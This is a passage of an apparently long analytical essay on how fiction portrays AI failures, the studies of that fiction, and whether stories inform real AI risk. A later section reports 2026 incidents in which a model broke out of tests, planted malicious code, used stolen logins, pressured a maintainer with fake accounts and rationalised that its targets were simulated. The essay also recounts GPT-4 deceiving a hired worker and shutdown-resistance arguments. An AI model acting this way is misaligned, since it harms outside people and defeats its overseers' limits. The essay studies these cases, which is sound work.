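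The largest group is made up of 46 humanlike characters, such as Astro Boy and Asimov's robots, and their most common job is housework. Another 18 are simple machines that do one task and learn very little. The 26 "buddies", including HAL 9000, are minds built into tools such as vehicles. The remaining 25, all from 1970 or later, are networked systems that run buildings or whole societies, like Skynet in *The Terminator*.

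The researchers' descriptions of these groups include two of the causes of surprise. They say the simple machines often damage society by being inflexible, which is close to literal obedience, and that some of the buddies get out of control because their orders create dilemmas.

The characters are also friendlier than a viewer of Hollywood films might expect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the humanlike characters average 0.84 for friendliness and the networked systems 0.82, while the simple machines average 0.58 and the buddies 0.56. The overall average is about 0.73. But the experts were looking for variety, influence and originality, and they kept only the original when several AIs were alike, so the sample is better evidence of the range of characters than of how common each kind is. The sample also depends on the experts' tastes. The paper recommends *Beatless*, a novel by one of its own authors,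 Satoshi Hase, as a guide to the ethics of future AI.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and artificial intelligence rather than rely on experts' tastes. They found 113, which seems low for a search meant to catch every film on the subject. They collected 565 pages of plot synopses and ran them through a program that groups passages with similar vocabulary. The program sorted 73 per cent of the text into six groups, which they reduced to four portrayals by asking whether the AI is an individual or a system, and whether it is for or against humanity.

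The largest group, with 27 per cent of the classified text, is labelled "antagonist", and the next, with 22 per cent, is "support". These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more, and the figures don't show whether hostile AIs outnumber helpful ones in films. The typical words of the antagonist group include "door", "truck", "window" and "gun", and those of the support group include "ship", "planet" and "imperial". The program seems to have grouped the text by features such as the chases in the *Terminator* films and the space battles in the *Star Wars* films, and the researchers then interpreted what the groups meant for AI. The sample also includes *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's life.

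In January 2026, a Japanese team announced a study of AI in films, animation, literature and games. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* reports that fictional AIs range from simple tools to helpers, companions and equal partners, and that some pursue goals of their own. A Japanese-language announcement from the university describes these roles as stages, with portrayals moving from tool towards partner over time.

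The stories convincingly show a range of relationships between people and robots, but the evidence that these changed in one direction over time is weaker. Radius, a robot in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, demanded to be master over people in 1920, well before the era of helpful robot companions. Sympathy for robots has also risen and fallen more than once since then, and the humanlike type in Osawa and colleagues' sample appears in every decade. Writers may have added new relationships without giving up the old ones.

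### The SciFi-Benchmark

The largest of these projects instead tests whether AI systems make decisions that people approve of. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used a language model to list 824 works in which a robot or AI makes a good or bad decision. The model recalled the important moments in each work and turned them into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Each question describes a situation from the machine's point of view and asks what it should do. The answers include what the machine did in the story and alternatives that the model invented.

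In the question about HAL, for example, one astronaut is dead and the other wants to come back into the ship. All three people who judged the answers approved of opening the airlock and explaining the real purpose of the mission. They all rejected keeping the astronaut outside, even in a version where HAL pretends something is broken while secretly arranging a rescue.

People approved of 21.2 per cent of the decisions the fictional machines made. This figure covers only six of the 824 works in the collection, from which the judges saw 264 answers to 51 questions. Five of the six are *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. The sixth, *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is one of the collection's 95 scientific books. It contributes a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

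The main results also exclude every answer on which the three judges disagreed, which reduces the 264 answers to 189. The percentage must be based on even fewer fictional decisions. If each of the 51 questions supplies at most one decision, the only fraction that rounds to 21.2 per cent is 7 out of 33. Judging a single scene differently would then change the result by about three percentage points.

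The scenes are not always accurate, because the model worked from memory. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the model's Skynet launches nuclear missiles to protect the planet, whereas in the film it launches them because it sees people as a threat to itself. The model's HAL kills the first astronaut by making his pod fail, while in Kubrick's film HAL uses the pod to attack him. Such changes matter little for a test of moral judgement, since an invented dilemma can be as hard as one from an actual story, but they make the scenes an unreliable guide to what happens in fiction.

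Even with perfect recall, a low score would be unsurprising, because the model searched for moments when a machine made an important decision, and plots need some of those decisions to go wrong. WALL-E spends centuries compacting rubbish without harming anyone, but the question about him concerns the day he finds a plant.

Sermanet and colleagues contrast the 21.2 per cent with the result for a real system, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the judges on 79.4 per cent of the answers. When given a written set of rules to apply, it agreed on up to 95.8 per cent, and one of the sets that did this well was an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws. But Gemini only had to say whether each answer on a list was acceptable, while the fictional machines had to act, so a system might do very well on this kind of test and still behave badly in the situations the stories describe.

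### How often does each cause occur?

No study has had readers count how often each of the five causes of surprise appears in fiction. The nearest thing is another part of the SciFi-Benchmark, in which a language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The seven most frequent tags were:

| Reason for the bad decision | Share | Nearest cause of surprise |
|---|---|---|
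| Misinterpretation of directives | 14.8% | Literal obedience |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% | None |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% | Rule conflict |
| Questionable risk assessment | 11.3% | None |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% | None |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% | A will of its own |
| Lack of common sense | 3.7% | Literal obedience |

The matches in the last column are approximate. A machine can misinterpret a directive because it misunderstands it, whereas Williamson's humanoids know what Underhill wants. A utilitarian calculation, which accepts harm to some people for a greater total benefit, could come from an order taken too literally, a rule such as the First Law (as in "The Evitable Conflict"), or values the machine developed itself.

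Even so, the figures give some support to the close readings, because problems with orders and goals are near the top of the list and plain self-preservation is well below them. The low figure for self-preservation contrasts with the common summary of the genre as machines fighting for survival, but it would be more persuasive if a person had checked the tags.

Neither upbringing nor unreadable thinking is among the ten most common tags, but this doesn't show that they are rare. The model tagged the reasons for machines' decisions, and being hard to read is not a reason for a decision. Upbringing shapes behaviour over years, so a list of separate moments would tend to miss it. For example, someone who read only the scene in which Frankenstein's creature strangles a child would tag the motive as revenge.

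A proper count of causes would need them defined beforehand, a random sample of works, and at least two readers for each work. Readers would also need the option to choose more than one cause, since the characters in *R.U.R.* disagree about why the robots rebelled.

### Japan, China and Hollywood

The samples come overwhelmingly from a few countries. Of the 115 characters that Osawa and colleagues studied, 55 first appeared in Japan, 52 in the United States and none in China. Peiro and colleagues cite a 2020 report that gave American films 69 per cent of the European market, so even viewers in countries with their own film industries mostly see robots from American films.

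Japanese fiction includes both friendly and frightening machines, although people often contrast a West that fears robots with a Japan that loves them. The usual example of a friendly one is Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, a robot boy who protects people. In Kobo Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4* (1959), a forecasting computer reconstructs the mind of the scientist who runs it, and the reconstruction conspires to have him killed. In *Beatless*, AI systems influence people through their humanlike bodies, and particularly through people's reactions to gender. Osawa and colleagues chose examples of all three kinds, but did not compare the friendliness of Japanese and American characters, so we can't tell from their scores whether Japanese characters are friendlier.

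Surveys of attitudes also count against a simple contrast. In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues questioned 467 people in seven countries and found that Americans were the most positive about robots, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants belonged to online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they did not represent their countries well. Still, if Japanese stories had made the whole nation fond of robots, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it.

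The *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist text that probably took its present form around the fourth century, contains an old story about an artificial being that misbehaves. A craftsman named Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that walks, sings and dances, and at the end of the performance it winks at the king's concubines. The king is about to have Yan Shi executed, so Yan Shi hurriedly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king is delighted. The maker is the one in danger in this story, because the king thinks the figure is a man.

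The Chinese film *The Wandering Earth* (2019) is much closer to Hollywood's stories. Its computer, MOSS, watches the crew of a space station through a red camera eye like HAL's. When MOSS calculates that the Earth is lost, it decides to abandon everyone there and save the station, which carries human embryos. An astronaut destroys the computer to try a rescue that MOSS thinks will fail. Unlike HAL, MOSS is following a plan that the world's government has approved.

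The two examples show that a Chinese story can draw heavily on an American film and still change who is to blame, but they cannot show what is typical of China. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reviews research that compared countries and reports that Western stories have influenced people around the world, with local differences clearest in certain Asian countries. None of the students interviewed for the paper in Budapest mentioned a Hungarian story.

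### Do the stories change what people think?

The effect of stories is hard to measure because people choose what they watch. If viewers of *The Terminator* distrust military robots, the film may have made them distrustful, or distrustful people may enjoy that kind of film. Researchers can separate these explanations by choosing at random who watches the film.

In a survey published in 2018 that used random assignment, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, examined whether science fiction explains why so many Americans oppose autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. As the researchers explain in Good Authority, a politics website, they asked a representative sample of 1,000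 Americans about the weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". Half answered the questions about films first, which would have made them think of the films before they answered questions about the weapons.

Neither change had a significant effect on opinion in the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made no difference to support for a ban. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

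People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than other people did. This is a correlation, so it may reflect the kind of person who watches these films. Among the most devoted viewers, opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. This is stronger evidence of an effect, because the researchers chose the order of the questions. But the group was small, and researchers who look at enough small groups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

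Other American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI and gene editing, so the genre probably doesn't simply make viewers afraid of technology. These viewers may like technology in general but dislike the idea of arming it.

The survey tested a label and a reminder, not the films themselves. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, or a comedy about a man who says he can travel in time. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what service robots could do for old people. The difference was about one point on a five-point scale and was almost the same two weeks later.

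The film had no significant effect on students' willingness to use such a robot. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which students with a clearer idea of robots tended to feel that robots fit their own lives, and those who felt this tended to be more willing to use them. But they assigned only the films at random, so students who already liked robots might have found them both easier to picture and more attractive.

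The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on willingness. Based on the published figures, the film could have lowered willingness by a third of a point or raised it by two thirds. The robot in *Robot and Frank* is a likeable companion, so the result may not apply to *Ex Machina*.

### Easier to imagine the worst

Stories might affect what people can imagine without changing what they believe. Vicsek and Pinter investigated this by interviewing 60 university students, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. They were asked to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and were asked separately what they thought would happen.

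Students easily imagined bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships. Some just named a film, such as the one who answered "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were mostly vague, or small improvements on the present, such as robots that wash the dishes. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. One said that *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it.

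Very few of them believed what they had described. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most said the stories exaggerated real problems, and they usually put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the stories' gloom.

Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the two kinds of answer an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to the shortage of hopeful stories. This is plausible, but the interviews don't establish it, because disaster may be easier to describe than happiness on any subject. Asking the same students to imagine good and bad futures for medicine or farming would have helped to test this.

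The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. They also worried more about misinformation and jobs. They were different people from the first group, which could explain some of the change, but using a chatbot probably made some difference too.

People are poor judges of how much fiction has influenced them. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, and 67.5 per cent called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. In interviews in Budapest, eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, though seven of them had brought it up themselves. Neither mentioning a film nor claiming to be influenced by it proves that it changed anyone's mind. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review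 of English-language research, concludes that the effects on the general public are complex and depend heavily on context.

Researchers also disagree about which stories are missing. Jennifer Chubb and colleagues, who interviewed AI experts, warned of an "AI story crisis" and called for more realistic stories. Vicsek and Pinter want ambitious, hopeful ones, because a story about today's systems would not have helped their students imagine a better society. Both views have some merit. A realistic story about a biased hiring program might make an immediate problem easier to discuss, but it would not help the students say what they want from AI.

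### Researchers and governments

Fiction could have a large effect without changing public opinion if it reached the people who build machines or make the rules. Osawa and colleagues give many examples. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's book. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, has credited Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* and other novels. Robot charters from Chiba University and South Korea refer to the Three Laws. Two novelists, including Hase, have served on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

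These examples show that people in the field know the stories and enjoy referring to them, but a product's name is weak evidence that the product would not exist without the story. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard went further by interviewing AI researchers about what they read. Such interviews can show how scientists think a book affected them, but children who love robot stories may already be more likely to become engineers.

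Claims about governments are even harder to check. Carpenter (2016) observed in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and international policy but rarely test it empirically.

The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war because the computer treats his game as real. Fred Kaplan describes its influence in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later, he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

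The film seems to have made a difference here, since it prompted the president's question, which led to a review. But Vessey's answer came from officials who had looked into the matter, and experts had known about the danger for years. Willis Ware, an engineer who had warned about it in 1967, advised the film's writers. Reagan would have learned much less from the film if its writers had invented the weakness.

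The policy directive that followed *WarGames* was meant to keep intruders out of computers. It did not address the film's other danger, a machine that has access to nuclear weapons and cannot distinguish a game from a war.

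## Whether invented failures tell us anything about real machines

General Vessey could check whether the weakness in *WarGames* was real, but most of the other failures in these stories involved machines that did not exist when the stories were written, so nobody could check them then. People still cite these failures when they argue about AI.

A common example is Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. In *Terminator 2*, the United States puts Skynet in charge of its strategic defences. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its frightened operators try to switch it off, it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

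### A story is not an observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase "generalising from fictional evidence" for treating a fictional event as an observed case that makes a prediction more likely. The forum LessWrong traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time, when he brings up advanced AI, the first reply is about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He says these people don't believe the films, but they bring up the nuclear war that AI causes in *The Terminator* as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth.

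An observation supports a theory if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that a military computer will turn on its owners, and then sees *The Terminator*. Hollywood would have made the film whether or not such computers would be dangerous, so the chance should still be one in ten. Its director, James Cameron, has said that the film began with a fever dream of a metal skeleton coming out of a fire.

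Yudkowsky accepts that an author's opinion can be weak evidence if the author knows the subject and meant the story as a forecast. He also admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone once argued that Vernor Vinge must expect little from connecting brains to computers, because a character in one of his novels has such a connection and isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

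Yudkowsky also objects to starting from a film, even if everyone then doubts it. A future like *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, is one of an enormous number of possibilities. He describes it as a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of about one in 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits would raise its chance to about one in five, and only seven more would raise it to 97 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to show that a possibility deserves attention, and people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skip that step.

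This seems a little unfair to people who bring up films in ordinary conversation. Someone who mentions Skynet may only want to know whether a machine could stop people from switching it off. That is a good question, but it is a mistake to treat *The Terminator* as an answer to it.

### Good stories and detailed stories

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on how humanity might end, describes a related problem that Bostrom calls good-story bias. If people judge what is realistic by films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of outcomes that make good stories. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nobody to replace it. This may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Skynet, for example, leaves enough people alive to fight it for decades, which works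 against its own aims but gives the film a story.

Bostrom suggests that correcting for a bias toward good stories would shift probability from dramatic disasters to boring ones, and might raise the total estimated risk of extinction, though people sometimes use the same kind of point to dismiss worries about AI. He introduces the idea as a supposition, and a disaster isn't more likely just because it would make a bad film. The correction also applies only to people whose estimates came from stories. The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed could easily imagine the disasters they had seen in films, but mostly didn't expect them.

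Detail can mislead people too. Skynet's war requires at least five steps: a government gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons, the computer develops aims of its own, its operators notice and try to switch it off, it realises what they are doing, and it launches the missiles before they succeed. If these steps are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance, which is an invented and probably generous figure, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The whole story probably won't happen, even though each step is likely. Adding a sixth step with the same chance, in which the survivors form an army, would lower the figure to 26 per cent.

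Many people find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario was only one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

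This arithmetic counts against one particular story, but other stories may end the same way. If there were four independent routes to disaster, each with a 33 per cent chance, the overall chance of disaster would be about 80 per cent. Showing that Skynet is far-fetched therefore does very little to show that AI is safe.

### Machines that stand for people

Fiction may also depict machines unlike real ones. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Hermann warned readers of a scientific journal about relying on such stories. Her essay *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2023) explains that science fiction is drama for a human audience, so writers often give machines humanlike qualities or independence, whatever the technology can do. She thinks people who take these machines literally are likely to overlook more immediate harms, such as surveillance and discrimination.

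Skynet fits her description, since it has enemies and a motive. A real computer could start a nuclear war without either. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from fiction. Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Heffernan thinks he took a satire literally. She reads *R.U.R.* as an attack on a society that treats any increase in production and profit as progress, and thinks the AI industry would learn more from the play by reading it that way. She also suggests that people in the industry worry about rogue machines as an unconscious way of avoiding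 responsibility for the damage their companies do to society and the environment.

Butler's treatise is a poor basis for a forecast, but an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and Turing gave his own reasons. He thought that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These may be bad reasons, but a critic has to answer them, even if Turing first met the conclusion in a comic novel. Heffernan's psychological explanation is hard to test, and plenty of people worry about both rogue machines and the climate. Reading *R.U.R.* as a play about labour doesn't remove the worry about rogue machines, because its managers lose control of what they have made.

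People can also turn real events into stories of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter describes an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 failed a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, hired a human worker to solve it, and told him that it had impaired vision. Gefter calls this "wildly misleading" because the researchers running the test did much more than Harari's version suggests. The model did write the excuse about its eyesight, though.

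*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* gives an earlier example. In 2017, headlines reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots that had developed a secret language. Researchers had built the bots to negotiate with people. When the bots drifted away from ordinary English, the researchers adjusted the training to reward grammatical sentences. In both cases, the popular version described the machine as having a plan and left out most of what the people did.

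### Stories as thought experiments

Some good reasoning starts from imagined cases rather than observations. Galileo asked what would happen if someone tied a light stone to a heavy one and dropped them. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. Galileo could see that the theory contradicted itself without dropping anything.

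The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014) that novels and plays can teach people something in a similar way to laboratory experiments, which are also artificial. Scientists purify their samples and shut out interference so that the feature they care about stands out. A novelist can likewise arrange events to bring out a pattern that is hard to notice in ordinary life. Johan De Smedt and Helen De Cruz, in "The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction" (2015), think that science fiction and fantasy can even do better than philosophers' thought experiments, because the stories are longer, more moving and full of details that seem irrelevant, and so give readers a better sense of what an idea would mean in practice.

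De Smedt and De Cruz praise the vivid detail that Yudkowsky distrusts, but both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. Detail helps readers judge what living with Williamson's humanoids would be like, but it doesn't help them estimate the chance that somebody will build such machines, and may well distort that estimate.

A story can show that a failure is possible. The humanoids are a counterexample to the claim that a machine cannot do people serious harm if it understands them well and faithfully obeys a benevolent order. A story can also expose a hidden assumption, as "Runaround" does with the idea that ranking a robot's rules will settle every conflict. It can also test a moral judgement. Readers who are horrified by Douglas Adams's talking animal, which wants the diners to eat it, discover that they care about something besides consent, though they still have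 to decide whether their horror is justified.

Bostrom uses an invented failure this way in the same paper where he warns about good stories. He imagines someone asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example is as fictional as Skynet, but it has hardly any plot, and a reader can easily see what the instruction left out.

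A story works as an argument only if readers can check that the ending follows from the set-up. Anyone who accepts what Asimov says about the strength of Speedy's two Laws can work out that the robot will get stuck. Skynet's decision to exterminate humanity doesn't follow from its set-up. Cameron could have had the same computer copy itself somewhere safe or bargain with its operators. When another ending would have been just as plausible, the one on the screen mainly shows what the author preferred. A story can also be easy to follow but depend on something impossible, as *The Terminator* depends on time travel.

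Even so, the film contains a useful argument. A machine can't finish a task once somebody has switched it off, so a machine whose only goal is its task has a reason to prevent this. That would be true even if nobody had made the film. *Echoes of myth and magic* quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who expects that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its makers designed it very carefully. But the film can't show how likely a government is to hand its weapons to such a machine, or when. It also can't show that engineers couldn't build one that lets people switch it off, or that a machine that resisted would try to kill everybody.

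### Scenarios in the debate about AI

Some people who write about the risks of AI now use fiction deliberately. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, mostly month by month, as its AI systems take over AI research. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps using a system it has good reason to distrust, and more advanced systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, it shuts that system down and builds safer ones whose reasoning people can read.

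AI 2027 includes so many dated events that it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it had 30 independent details and each was 90 per cent likely, the chance of all of them being right would be about 4 per cent. Its authors did not claim that everything would happen as written. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later.

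Writing such a scenario makes flaws in the reasoning easier to find, whereas a claim as vague as "AI might escape human control" is hard to criticise. An author who has to say what happens next may notice that one step would not plausibly lead to another, and if the author doesn't notice, a critic can. Critics of *AI 2027* soon attacked the statistical model behind its dates, which they could not have done with a general warning.

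Readers should still check its claims separately. If the first year went roughly as written, that would support the assumptions about the speed of progress. It would be much weaker evidence about whether a later system would deceive its makers, which depends on different assumptions.

Yudkowsky has also written a scenario of this kind, with Nate Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a long story about Sable, an AI belonging to an invented company called Galvanic. Sable escapes the company's control, secretly gathers money and computers, and releases an engineered disease that makes people depend on AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to happen this way, but they still predict the outcome, which they compare to predicting that a stronger chess player will win without knowing the moves.

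This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, because he and Soares offer Sable as an illustration, not as an observed case. But the chess comparison assumes that a powerful AI would want something that leaves no room for people, which is one of the main points in dispute. Sable wants this because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the character that way. The story can at most show how a machine with such aims might succeed. The reasons for expecting those aims have to come from the argument in the rest of the book, though many readers will probably remember the disease better than that argument.

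Authors of scenarios also control how competently people respond. An alert engineer at Galvanic could have made the story much shorter.

### The incidents of 2026

By late 2026 there were real cases to consider alongside the invented ones. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI as companies that had disclosed undesired behaviour by their AI agents in recent months.

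Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a report in September on four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Each test asked a model to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library where programmers download code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

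Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. A story can't supply this kind of information. But the search doesn't show how often such cases occur in ordinary use, because the records came largely from tests and training, and the first stage selected only 9.2 million for closer review.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident in July. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 test runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

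Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then reran the scene in a simulation. They went back to the moment before the model submitted its code and edited its notes on its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the notes saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

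These incidents partly resemble literal obedience. Anthropic's instructions did not say which systems were off limits, though a human tester would probably have known without being told. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their makers intend, needed explicit instructions against such behaviour. The written prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of the 25 runs. The other three are harder to explain as literal obedience, because a servant that follows words exactly should also follow a prohibition, although this one came in the notes rather than the original order. Unlike Goethe's broom, which has no idea that the flood is unwelcome, Mythos 5 could describe the attack as wrong.

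Mythos 5 also faced a rule conflict of sorts. AISI's testers had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, so the model could not both succeed and stay within its limits. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* notes that Anthropic, in its published principles, tells Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". When their rules conflict, Speedy runs in circles and HAL starts making mistakes, but Mythos 5 carried on with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which various models attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other runs there may have been no conflict.

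Skynet is a poor match for Anthropic's four cases, in which the company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. One early model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task, which is almost the opposite of a machine resisting shutdown. Because Anthropic was investigating its own product, it matters that METR, an outside research organisation, is also investigating the incidents.

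Upbringing might be relevant, because training forms a model's behaviour much as experience forms that of Ted Chiang's digients. One of them, Natasha, learned the wrong lesson from praise. Anthropic looked for a similar problem in its training and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The company thinks that changes in training probably explain the improvement, but it can't yet say what originally went wrong.

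The investigators also had some of Caleb's difficulty in *Ex Machina* in judging whether Ava meant what she said. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had believed this, and in September it admitted that it had relied too much on what they said they believed. AISI was also unsure at first, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Unlike Caleb, researchers can return a language model to an earlier point, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently. They did this and found that what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings had surprisingly little influence on what it did.

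Mythos 5 kept finding bad reasons to believe that the people it was attacking weren't real. This behaviour worried both groups of investigators most, and none of the five causes covers it. In AISI's test, for instance, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. In fiction it is more often a human failing, as when Nathanael in "The Sandman" takes Olimpia's silence as a sign of a profound soul.

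Another of Anthropic's cases fits no better. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The attack was reckless, but it began with a fairly ordinary mistake about a name.

### Matches made after the event

Comparisons like these are easy to make once the facts are known. If each of the five causes independently had a 50 per cent chance of loosely fitting any given incident, at least one would fit 97 per cent of the time. Anyone who can also choose among hundreds of stories will almost always find one that looks like a prediction of what happened. Yudkowsky (2008) discusses the related problem of hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable to people who know the outcome than to people who had to guess it.

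*WarGames* shows how easily people can call a film prophetic. They would have done so if a model had mistaken an exercise for a real war. The models of 2026 did roughly the opposite and treated real systems as an exercise, but an admirer could still call the film prophetic.

In a fairer test, people would write down in advance what they would expect to see under each cause, then give the incidents, mixed with ordinary software accidents, to judges who don't know those predictions. For example, better information should stop a model that attacks because it lacks information, while a clear prohibition should stop one that attacks because nobody told it not to. In AISI's reruns, 16 pieces of information about the maintainer made no difference and a prohibition usually did, which favours the second explanation. But the prohibition was added to the information, and the result rests on 25 runs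 of a single scene. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 did stop when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

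## What language models learn from stories about AI

Stories may also affect real machines more directly, because companies train language models on them. Frankenstein's creature used *Paradise Lost* to work out what kind of being he was, and researchers have begun to ask whether something similar happens when a model is trained on stories about HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

The text that language models learn from includes a lot of fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite an analysis of about 170,000 books that Meta used to train its LLaMA model, about a third of which were fiction. They also compared two versions of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone, and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They conclude that fiction mainly teaches models to invent plausible people.

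### Predicting a character

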